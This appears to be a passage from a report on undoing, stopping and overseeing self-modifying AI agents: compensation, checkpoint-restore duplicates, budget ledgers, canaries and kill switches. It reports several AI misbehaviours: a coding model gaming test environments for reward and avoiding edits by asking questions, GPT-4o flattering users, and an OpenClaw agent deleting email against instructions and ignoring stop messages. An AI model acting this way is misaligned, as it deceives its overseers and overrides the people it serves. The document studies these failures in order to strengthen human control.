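The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the order first, the payment tool might reject a refund for an order that no longer exists. The email cannot be unsent, and in strict reverse order the agent sends the correction before the refund has gone through. If the refund then fails, the customer has received two false messages. The shop would do better to send the correction last, or to hold back the first email until the courier has accepted the parcel.

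STRATUS, a research system from 2025, uses the same idea to make automated repairs safer. Its agents detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services, and the system keeps their commands on a stack. If a repair leaves the service worse off, an undo agent reverses the commands, most recent first, and the system can then try a different repair. On two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, its repair success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. The method suits cloud services because many of the commands that configure them have an exact opposite, while far fewer commands in customer service do.

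Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply compensation to agents in general. A developer can add RAC to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. It works outside the agent's own reasoning:

1. **Log.** RAC records every tool call before it runs, then records the result.
2. **Retry.** If a call fails and the fault looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
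3. **Replace.** If that doesn't work, RAC asks a language model for another way to do the same thing.
4. **Undo.** If no alternative works, RAC compensates every action in the log, starting with the latest, and gives the agent a summary of what happened.

To undo a flight booking, RAC must identify "cancel flight" as the opposite of "book flight" and determine where to find the confirmation number. It checks the developer's settings first, then the tool's published description. If neither provides this information, it uses a language model to infer it.

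The hardest test required an agent to book flights for three people one at a time. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance, managed it in one, and ordinary agents in none. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs. The researchers suspect hallucination caused these failures, but three runs per method are too few to conclude much from either result.

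On an established benchmark of customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, about as often as SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues write that RAC was faster on the telecom tasks, but their table shows it taking 58 seconds per task, compared with 32 for SagaLLM. They say RAC's main advantage is speed and economy on complex problems, where SagaLLM often got stuck in replanning loops.

RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. The researchers chose this so that harmless tools, such as one that prints text to a screen, would not block a rollback. But if RAC found nothing that could offset the shop's email tool, it would skip the email and finish the rollback with the customer still expecting a lamp on Thursday. For tools that reach outside the company, the safer default is to treat an action as irreversible until someone has classified it.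 This matters most for tools the agent has made for itself, because nobody has written compensations for them.

### When restoring an agent repeats an action

A rollback can also cause new external effects. If the operator restores a checkpoint saved just before a payment, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may make it again.

Ordinary software guards against duplicate requests by attaching a unique reference to each one. If a program crashes and repeats a payment request, the bank recognises the reference and ignores the duplicate. This works only if the program sends the same reference again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restored language model writes the request afresh and can produce a different reference.

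In one example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a payment reference and the payment succeeds. It then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework automatically restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent tries again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a separate payment and Bob ends up with $1,000. He can repeat the trick, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

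Zheng and colleagues tested restores on a simulated bank. All 10 restores produced a duplicate payment, and 10 runs without a restore produced none. They used one model and one coding tool, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But users of all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed had reported tool calls that ran twice or related faults, and none of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

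The researchers propose a checkpoint guard, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log:

- **The same request in new words.** The amount and recipient match but the reference differs. ACRFence returns the recorded result, and no second payment takes place.
- **A different request.** The recipient or amount has changed. ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier one, and lets the agent continue only on an explicit new branch.
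- **A used approval.** The call relies on permission that an earlier call consumed. ACRFence informs the agent before it makes the attempt.

The explicit branch exists because an operator may have restored the agent to make it do something different. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but have not built the defence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be tricked. For payments, the shop could more simply use a small program outside the model to derive the reference from the order number, so that a repeated request would carry the same reference. The program would also have to number partial refunds on the same order, or the bank would reject the second as a duplicate.

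*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) measured what frameworks do with completed work when a run resumes. The core tests used small programs without a language model, so differences in wording could not explain the results. A log outside each framework counted how often each action really happened.

| Framework | What it did with completed work |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Did not repeat it after a pause for approval, but did repeat it after a crash |
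| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeated the part of a step before a wait for a person, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI | Repeated it after a crash, although its documentation says that a restored run does not |
| pydantic-graph | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so repeated nothing |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Repeated nothing when the same saved state was loaded twice |

A developer who moves a refund workflow from one of these frameworks to another could therefore introduce double payments without changing the workflow. The results cover particular versions and uses of the frameworks, and Khan does not estimate how often the faults occur in practice.

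CrewAI's fault is the hardest to notice. In one test, the program kept a running total in its saved state, and a completed step ran again after a restore. The total was still correct because the framework had rebuilt it from the beginning, but the outside log showed that the step had acted twice. If that step charged a card, the customer would pay twice and the agent's records would look correct, so the shop should compare those records with the payment company's after any restore.

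LangGraph could also run an approved action more than once when several processes answered the same approval request at nearly the same time. With 16 processes, the action ran 16 times in each of the ten repetitions. The risk lasts for about as long as the approved step takes to run. If a refund spends five seconds waiting for the payment company, a second delivery of the same approval during that time could pay the customer again. Khan built an optional gate that admits one process and refuses the rest, and it worked in every repetition.

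These faults are avoidable. DBOS, an engine designed to record each step durably and resume from the record, passed every check that Khan ran on it. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to act on an approval, but a shop would hardly notice the delay when a person gives the approval.

### What grows from a bad memory

Deleting a bad memory does not delete what the agent has made from it. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that the shop never asks for photographs of broken glassware. This is false, but the agent saves it as a note and, over the next month, produces three generations of material derived from it.

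| Item | Where it came from | What deleting the note changes | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note | The customer's message | The note is gone | Deletion |
| First generation: a summary, "Glassware: refund without a photo" | A nightly job combined the note with 40 genuine ones | Nothing | Writing the summary again from the other 40 notes |
| Second generation: a refund tool that skips the photo check for glassware | The agent built it from the summary | Nothing | Disabling the tool or restoring the check |
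| Third generation: new model weights | A monthly job trained the model on well-rated conversations, many of which used the tool | Nothing | Restoring earlier weights, or training again without those conversations |

An operator who deletes the note removes the only item that looks suspicious. The summary reads like shop policy, the tool contains an unexplained line of code, and nobody can read the lesson in the weights. The operator can undo only the descendants they find. If they miss the tool, its refunds will keep getting high ratings, and next month's training will teach the model the same lesson again.

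*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, explains that repair is harder to demonstrate than damage because proving an attack works takes one path from the bad input to the bad action, while proving recovery means dealing with every place where the influence could become active again. The survey found plenty of work on keeping bad items out and blocking their immediate effects, but little evidence on repairing what was derived from those items or on what happens once the agent starts adapting again. A defence that stops an agent from issuing one bad refund would score well on most current tests even if the cause remained in the agent's memory.

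The original item can be true and written in good faith. Suppose the agent correctly notes that it waived the photograph for one customer whose camera was broken. If the nightly job shortens this to "photo not always needed", the exception becomes a rule for all customers. Chen and colleagues describe this as legitimate state that becomes unsafe because the agent reuses it more widely than the original circumstances justified. An operator searching for malicious messages would not find the note.

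An operator can more easily trace what a bad note affected if each summary lists the notes it is based on and each tool lists the summaries it is based on. The program that saves these items should record the links, because a language model cannot reliably identify which of its memories influenced an answer. Even with accurate links, most of what the agent has made after a month may trace back to a summary that included the note, and the operator then has to decide how much of it the note affected.

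The operator can instead restore every layer to its state before the customer's message. This removes all four items from the agent without any search, but it also discards a month of useful learning, and the old version must still be compatible with the systems around it. It does not remove copies elsewhere, such as a summary that the agent shared with a second agent. With either method, a fair test is to run the repaired agent on a copy of the shop's data through several nights of edits, then ask it for a refund on a broken glass.

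*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works relevant to agents that keep state between sessions and found that only 27, about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism. The researchers call their collection a scoped map rather than an exhaustive census, so the figure does not mean that 94% of deployed agents lack rollback. A paper on memory retrieval may have had no reason to describe a rollback mechanism, and a commercial product with a full version history may not be in the collection. Even where a mechanism exists, it may not reach derived state. The count does support the survey's more modest conclusion that researchers have focused much more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how they recover from it.

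### Permission that has already been used

Restoring an agent can also give it back permission it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to delete one customer's data after a lawful request. A manager approves, and the agent receives a token good for one deletion and uses it to delete the data. The employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent has the token again, with no record of using it, and deletes a different customer's data on the employee's instructions.

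In the researchers' tests, reusing a token after a rollback worked both times they tried it on a server that checked only whether the token was genuine. A server that also kept its own list of used tokens refused every attempt. The rollback could not change that list because it was stored outside the agent.

Budgets have the same weakness, and self-modification makes it worse because an agent can exist in several versions at once. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two modified copies of itself. Each copy passes a safety check and inherits its parent's permissions, so together they can spend 200. Checking the copies one at a time would never reveal the problem, because neither has broken a rule.

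Their remedy is a ledger outside the agents that treats authority as something to divide rather than copy. At every moment it enforces

total already spent + budgets left to all active versions ≤ original grant.

When an agent splits, the ledger retires the parent and activates the children in a single step, and the children's budgets can add up to no more than what the parent had left. A rollback follows the same logic. The restored version may be identical to an old one down to the last letter, but the ledger registers it as a new generation, with its own number and a fresh approval. Its budget comes from whatever the version it replaces had left. It gets no refund for what earlier versions spent, and it cannot use their old approvals. With a grant of 100, this might go as follows:

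| Event | Spent so far | Left to active versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner grants 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The agent spends 30 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| It splits into A and B | 30 | A 40, B 30 | 100 |
| A spends 25 | 55 | A 15, B 30 | 100 |
| The operator rolls A back to its state just after the split | 55 | Restored A 15, B 30 | 100 |

A's saved state from just after the split includes a budget of 40. If the operator restored that budget along with the rest of the state, the total would rise to 125, and each further rollback could add more.

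Under this rule, if a faulty agent has spent its whole budget, the good version that replaces it cannot pay anyone until somebody issues a new grant. Zhu and Wang require that grant to come from a source independent of the agent, and they allow it only when no version under the old grant is still active. This stops an agent from renewing its own budget, but the shop needs someone who can issue grants on weekends, or legitimate refunds will wait until Monday.

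When the operator revokes one version in the ledger, every version descended from it also loses its permissions, including copies that were offline at the time. If one of these copies starts up a week later, the ledger will refuse its first payment. Revocation stops the copy from acting through the ledger, but the copy may still be running.

Zhu and Wang proved these properties under ten assumptions and tested a prototype on 32 prepared cases. It correctly allowed 14 and correctly refused the other 18. A simpler rule that checked each new version against a fixed ceiling got 29 right, and one of its mistakes let sibling versions copy a budget. They also killed the program at 16 points during a handover from one version to the next, and each time it recovered with exactly one active version.

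The prototype also handled one modified descendant from each of two public systems. One was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, but the researchers supplied the edit themselves and did not run the system's full self-modification cycle. The prototype also does not verify who is sending it commands, so a real deployment would have to add that check. Its most demanding assumption is that every payment passes through the program that checks the ledger. An agent could spend money that the ledger did not record if it found another payment token on the machine, as the agent at PocketOS found a token for the company's hosting service.

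## Deciding when to stop or revert

An operator with a working switch and a full set of saved versions still has to notice that something is wrong and decide to act. In the exposure sum for the shop's runaway agent, detection and decision took 15 of the 16 minutes before the stop. A program can make some of these decisions in seconds, but others need a person because the same reading could come from a fault or a busy day.

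### Signals that can trip a switch

A signal suits an automatic trigger if the operator can set a threshold in advance and a false alarm costs little compared with waiting for a person. For the shop, the division might look like this:

| Signal | Example | Who decides | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The process dies three times in the ten minutes after an edit | A program | Restore the previous version |
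| Errors | 10% of calls to the payment company fail, up from 1% | A program | Turn off the failing function |
| Spending | Refunds pass $2,000 in an hour | A program | Turn off refunds and call someone |
| Complaints | Complaints rise from 1% to 1.5% of conversations | A person, after an automatic alert | Block further edits and read the complaints |
| Change of tone | Replies have become oddly flattering | A person who reads conversations | Compare them with last week's |

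The spending trigger matters most for this agent because the other four signals could look normal or better while the shop loses money. When the agent grants every refund, nothing crashes, its calls to the payment company succeed, and customers complain less and rate it more highly.

Complaints can also point in opposite directions, and no threshold could have chosen among OpenAI's responses to complaints about ChatGPT. In April 2025 users objected that it had begun to flatter them. That August OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5, and users objected that the new one was cold. According to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine’s Day* (2026), OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o, then announced its retirement for February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day. Reverting a personality change can also hurt people. *Chatbot attachment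 issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions responded to a personality update with grief. An older version isn't always the remedy. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026) recounts that when users found ChatGPT preachy in early 2026, OpenAI released a new model with a plainer tone.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error from the system's state. The study relied on a language model to read and label the runs. It also included only failed runs, so it can't show how often similar warnings appear in successful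 ones, and a trigger built on them might produce frequent false alarms. Still, the results favour a separate checker over trusting the agent to report its own errors.

The 95 runs are also evidence against automatic restores. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again.

### How long a canary needs

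In a canary release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. This limits the harm a bad version can do and separates the effect of the change from the effects of outside events, such as a courier strike, that hit both groups. The version under test has to stay fixed throughout, or the results will combine the effects of different versions.

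How many users the comparison needs depends on how small a difference the operator wants to detect. Suppose 1% of customers complain about the old version and 1.5% about the new one. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means that two equally good versions will look different one time in 20, and 80% power, which means that the test will catch a real difference of this size four times in five. With those standards, a common rule of thumb gives the number of users in each group as

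*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. Here that is

16 × 0.0125 × 0.9875 / 0.005² = 7,900.

If each group gains 1,000 users an hour, the comparison takes about eight hours. Larger faults show up much sooner:

| Complaint rate, against 1% for the old version | Users needed in each group | Time at 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
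| 10% | about 100 | 6 minutes |
| 3% | about 800 | 47 minutes |
| 1.5% | 7,900 | 8 hours |
| 1.1% | about 166,000 | 7 days |

A system that changes itself every hour therefore replaces each version when the test has only an eighth of the users it needs. The operator will catch a version that triples complaints but will usually miss one that raises them by half. The shop's agent changes itself only once a night, but if each group gains 1,000 customers a day, the shop needs eight days to judge an edit, and the agent has made seven more by then. The shop can have the agent edit less often, settle for catching only large faults, or find a signal that occurs more often than complaints.

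Checking the comparison repeatedly and acting on the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance rises from 5% to about 14%. Methods designed for repeated checking avoid this increase, but they require stronger evidence at each check.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The code editor company Cursor retrains its deployed coding model, Composer, faster than most companies retrain theirs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can put a new checkpoint into service every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if no significant regression appears.

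At 1,000 users an hour in each group, five hours would yield 5,000 of the 7,900 users that the complaint test requires. Cursor has far more traffic. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. If 1% of those went to a canary, 7,900 requests would arrive in about three minutes. The real test would need more requests because those from the same programmer resemble each other, but Cursor has enough users when the signal is as common as accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours.

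How quickly Cursor can decide to revert depends on how long a signal takes to arrive. Composer's users mostly respond within an hour, though Jackson and colleagues expect longer waits as agents take on longer tasks. If a flaw surfaces when someone runs the code a week later, more than 30 newer checkpoints may have followed the one that produced it.

So the decision relies heavily on tests before deployment, and a model can behave differently in a test. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. Cursor also compares versions on live users. In one such comparison, 2.28% more of Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code, and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Those figures describe the improvement from this kind of training,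 but they don't establish that each five-hourly checkpoint was better than the one before.

Cursor gives an example of a fault that grows slowly. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The share of sessions with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Someone who compared each checkpoint only with the one from five hours earlier could easily have missed the decline.

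### Gandalf and automated rollout decisions

Large cloud companies automated part of this decision years ago, for updates that people write. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft system that monitors updates as they spread through the Azure cloud and halts those that appear to cause faults. The hard part was telling whether an update had caused a fault, and which one, because Azure had more than 300 deployments a day and faulty hardware constantly produced errors too.

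Gandalf uses voting to identify which update caused a fault. Each fault on a machine counts against every update that reached the machine shortly before it, and in favour of every update that arrived afterwards. Because an update reaches thousands of machines at different times, votes against the real cause gradually accumulate. A fast analysis covers the hour on either side of an update and takes about five minutes to decide. A slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. The slower analysis caught a network update that began to crash machines a day after it arrived.

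| Type of update | Precision (share of halts that were justified) | Recall (share of harmful updates halted), as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the machines that host customers' programs | 92.4% | 100% |
| Services that manage those machines | 94.9% | 99.8% |

The recall figures are less impressive than they look. The 100% means that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf may still have missed smaller faults. For the management services, the paper reports 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and 2 real faults that Gandalf missed. Gandalf therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, which is a recall of about 95% on the usual definition. The published 99.8% matches the share of roughly 1,200 deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, but most of those deployments had no fault to miss.

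In one case, people wrongly overruled Gandalf. It halted an update at an early stage, but the team responsible argued from experience that their work hadn't caused the faults, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf halted it again at the next stage for the same reason, and this time the team investigated and found the bug. A fix was already in place by the time customers at that stage reported problems.

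Microsoft Azure describes Gandalf as working alongside local monitors, staged release policies and tests before release, so it did not take over the decision entirely. Later in 2020, Levy, Yao and colleagues turned to predicting failures and acting before those failures interrupted customers' machines, in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*. STRATUS, the 2025 system that undoes its own failed repairs, also uses language-model agents for some of the repair work.

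The voting method would not help the shop much. Its agent has one prompt, so an edit reaches every conversation at once and there are no staggered arrivals to compare. A canary release would create them by sending the edit to some conversations first. Gandalf's baseline for normal behavior also comes from the previous 30 days, which would cover 30 versions of an agent that edits itself nightly.

### A rule for adopting the agent's own changes

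Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a rule for changes that an agent proposes to itself. The paper appeared in November 2026. Under the rule, a proposed change goes through five stages:

1. **Freeze.** Nobody, including the agent, may alter the candidate from this point on.
2. **Test on fresh data.** The candidate faces cases that played no part in creating it. It must beat the current version on a main goal by a margin that the operator set beforehand.
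3. **Protect other abilities.** On each ability that the operator wants to keep, the candidate may fall only slightly below a fixed reference version.
4. **Check hard limits.** These include permissions, spending ceilings and required approvals. A high score cannot make up for breaking one.
5. **Run a canary.** The candidate serves limited traffic under written stop conditions, and the current version returns if the candidate fails them.

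If the candidate fails and somebody uses the results to improve it, the improved version needs new test data.

The scores in stages 2 and 3 usually come from an evaluator, often another language model, and a change may raise the evaluator's scores without helping anyone. Lonkar therefore has the operator score a separate sample twice, once with the evaluator and once with a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of people. The average difference between the two sets of scores is an estimate of the evaluator's bias. The rule subtracts this estimate and an allowance for sampling error in both samples from the candidate's score.

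If an update lowers the true score by 0.10 but the evaluator overrates it by 0.25, the update appears to gain 0.15, well above the required 0.05. Subtracting the bias gives the true loss of 0.10, so the rule rejects the update.

Lonkar simulated this 3,000 times, with ten updates in each run and an even chance that each update was harmful. Accepting the biased evaluator's scores let at least one harmful update through in 2,997 runs. By chance, about three of the runs should contain no harmful updates, so the uncorrected rule probably failed in every run where it could. The calibrated rule let none through. The difference depends on the size of the bias. At a bias of 0.10, the harmful update appears to change nothing, and both rules reject it every time.

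Calibration can also fail completely. In another test, the bias estimated from the calibration sample was 0.05, but the true bias was 0.25. After correction, the harmful updates appeared to gain 0.10, and the calibrated rule accepted at least one of them in every one of the 3,000 runs. This could happen at the shop if staff calibrated the evaluator on ordinary delivery questions but the agent's latest edit concerned refunds.

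These numbers are simulated, and Lonkar tested no real agent. The rule also needs a lot of data. In an example with three measures and an effect of 0.1 above the threshold, it requires 84,564 scored cases per measure to judge the first update, and about four fifths of those need the trustworthy procedure. By the hundredth update the total is 231,929, because the rule spreads a fixed allowance for error over an unlimited series of updates. An agent that edits itself every night makes its hundredth update in little more than three months. The formula is deliberately cautious, and smaller samples can work, but with 5,000 cases in each of the two samples, the calibrated rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates. The shop could freeze its candidates, test them on fresh conversations and keep a fixed reference, but it could not collect enough scored cases for the guarantee.

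Comparing each update with a fixed reference takes few resources and catches a gradual decline that nightly comparisons miss. Suppose the agent scores 90 out of 100 on handling damaged parcels, and the operator tolerates a loss of 2 points. Ten updates that each lose 1 point would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but they would leave the score at 80. If each update were compared with the original 90 instead, the third would fail because it would bring the score down to 87.

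A reference eventually goes out of date, because the shop starts selling something new or changes its returns policy. Lonkar lets the operator replace it only after testing the new reference against the old one, with a tolerance for that step too. The agent's total loss is then at most the sum of the tolerances. Four replacements at 1 point each, plus the usual 2 points, allow a total loss of 6 points. This limit holds only if the test stays the same throughout.

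### Three public reversals

The makers of Tay, ChatGPT and Grok each publicly withdrew their chatbot or reversed a change to it, and these cases give a rough idea of how long each part of the decision takes. Tay, the oldest, comes closest to a self-modifying system because it learned from the people who talked to it, whereas people wrote the changes to ChatGPT and Grok.

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Tay, March 2016 |
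|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses | Posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler | Posted racist messages |
| Time to detect | About two days after the full release | Overnight | Under 24 hours, including the decision |
| Time to decide | Hours for a first fix, a day for a rollback | Part of a day | Not reported separately |
| Time to restore | About 24 hours | About four days | Withdrawn indefinitely |

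OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a flattering update to GPT-4o passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful by itself. The combined model did well on OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before deployment measured flattery. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because the other results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

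A larger trial would only have made OpenAI surer of the wrong answer, because people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so the fault improved the results. The public was in the same position as the biased evaluator in Lonkar's simulation. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour even when the figures look good. That seems sensible, though we can't tell from one case told in hindsight how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

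OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it made a quick change to the model's prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the earlier model. The rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, and free users got the old model back before paying users, according to The Decoder (2025).

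xAI's chatbot Grok failed more visibly. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot restored obsolete instructions to its prompt, much as a reused flag revived old code at Knight Capital. The instructions were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. Staff noticed the results the next morning and began to investigate. xAI disabled the chatbot at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update went live.

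xAI's statement doesn't divide those daytime hours between investigating and deciding. But nobody needs to know which line of a prompt is at fault to see that a chatbot is praising Hitler, and xAI could have disabled it first and run its experiments afterwards. Finding the cause matters for the restart. The account came back on Saturday, four days after xAI froze it, according to Dataconomy (2025), and in that time the company removed the old instructions and reworked the system around them.

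In January 2026, after people used Grok's image tool to make sexual deepfakes, xAI limited the tool to paying users. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called this a blunt instrument that would not stop the images, since anyone could subscribe for a month. The restriction cut off many harmless users and left the fault in place for subscribers.

In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversation, on Twitter. Users taught it to post abuse, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours to make adjustments, according to BBC's *Tay*. By then it had posted more than 96,000 times (Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*), or at least 4,000 times an hour, though nobody has published the share of posts that were offensive. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group and soon withdrew Tay, saying it would return only when the company could better anticipate such attacks. Microsoft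 could presumably have restored the original version, but it would have learned the same things from the same people within a day.

### Who may press the switch

At Grok's worst, almost any employee could have made the right decision. Most alarms are less clear, and the operator has to weigh the harm of waiting against the cost of stopping for nothing. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm done while somebody checks it, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping first and checking afterwards is better when

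*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or *q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a check takes 30 minutes and a needless stop of that length costs the shop $500 in annoyed customers. If the alarm is that the agent is sending 40 wrong messages a minute, and each costs $5 to fix, a real fault would cost $6,000 during the check. The shop should then stop the agent at once if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 500/6,500, or about 8%. If the alarm concerns a slightly gushing tone that does $100 of harm in half an hour, the threshold is 500/600, or about 83%, and it makes sense to read some conversations first.

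Acting on an 8% chance means that about 12 of every 13 stops are needless, and the calculation does not account for lost trust. Li and colleagues observe that developers who waste time on false alarms stop trusting the system that raises them. Among Gandalf's users at Microsoft, small teams preferred few false alarms, while teams with critical services insisted on missing nothing. For an urgent security update to millions of machines, Microsoft tuned Gandalf to catch nearly everything, because it had enough engineers to check every alarm. The shop's four staff could not do that at night, so only the spending and crash triggers should act unattended, with thresholds high enough that they rarely fire by mistake.

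Lonkar requires every canary to have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. Giving that authority to a single senior person is risky because everyone else then has to wait for that person to act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its responders avoids this delay by making a pause the default and requiring a reason to continue.

Restarting should have stricter rules than stopping. The team that dismissed Gandalf's warning was judging its own update, and an agent's account of its own edit should carry no more weight than that team's judgment. The shop could let anyone on shift turn off refunds without asking permission or being blamed for a false alarm, but require a second person to turn them back on. That second person may be hard to find on a Saturday night, in which case customers would wait until morning for their money. But if nobody on shift could turn refunds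 off, the agent might keep paying them all night.

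## How operators lose access to the controls

Letting anyone on shift turn off refunds helps only if that person can reach the control. In the exposure sum, a switch 30 minutes away instead of 1 more than doubled the damage. In several documented incidents the operators needed hours, usually because the control depended on something that had failed along with the system. The causes fall into six groups:

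| Cause | What the control depends on | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The stop travels through the system | The agent reading a message and acting on it | The manager types "please stop paying people" into the agent's chat |
| The controls share the failed network | A working connection to the servers | The agent floods the network that staff use to log in |
| The login depends on the failed service | A working login page | Staff sign in through a page that the agent maintains |
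| The flag service is down | Another company's servers | Nobody can change the refund flag |
| The correction cannot reach the machine | A machine healthy enough to receive it | The agent crashes before it loads the restored prompt |
| People lack knowledge or permission | Someone who knows the switch and may use it | The only person with the password is on a flight |

Most documented cases are outages of ordinary software, in which the system had already stopped working and operators' loss of access delayed its recovery. The lengths of these delays are useful for planning, but a runaway agent would keep acting during the delay, so the harm could be of a different kind.

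### A stop message treated as conversation

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini desktop computer, and she messaged it from her phone. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to, but it began deleting email in bulk.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of her conversation with the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she wrote "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. Yue ran to the Mac mini and regained control by killing all its processes, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). The whole episode must have lasted longer than the three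 minutes the screenshot covers.

Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete her emails. All the accounts are based on what Yue posted.

Yue attributed the deletions to compaction, in which the program around a language model replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary. The program does this when the conversation grows too long for the model to read at once. Her instructions had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. Compaction is a form of self-modification because the software writes a summary that affects what the agent does next.

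The lost instruction does not explain why the agent failed to stop. Ordinary code checked for OpenClaw's stop command, so the model did not have to understand it. Before the change titled *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a message stopped the agent only if it consisted of "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's four messages would have matched, so the program probably passed them to the agent as conversation. This is an inference from the code, because nobody has published the logs or said which version she was running.

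The messages may also have been waiting in a queue. According to the documentation for OpenSoul, apparently a project derived from OpenClaw, the program by default holds messages sent during a run and delivers them together when the run ends. If Yue's version did the same, the agent would have read "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it had finished deleting.

Someone on X told Yue that "stop" alone would have worked. People in a hurry tend to write what they mean, and she had no reason to expect that adding a word would disable the command, though a PC Gamer article (2026) called it odd that she had not tried "stop" by itself. This mistake is more likely with an agent that understands ordinary sentences, because users get out of the habit of typing exact commands.

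OpenClaw soon expanded its list of stop phrases. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages, and it began accepting exclamation marks, though the release notes don't mention Yue (OpenClaw, 2026). According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, three of her four messages would now stop a run, and the fourth was a question. A message must still match a stop phrase exactly, so the agent would treat "stop deleting my email" as ordinary conversation. The FAQ no longer lists "wait", which used to work.

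Processes that the agent has started in the background remain a gap. According to the FAQ, users should end one by asking the agent to kill it, so the stop request again goes through the system that has to be stopped.

Better compaction would have prevented this accident, but a reliable stop would also limit accidents with other causes. If the operator fixed only the compaction, they would still have to run to the computer to stop another accident.

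### Controls on the network that failed

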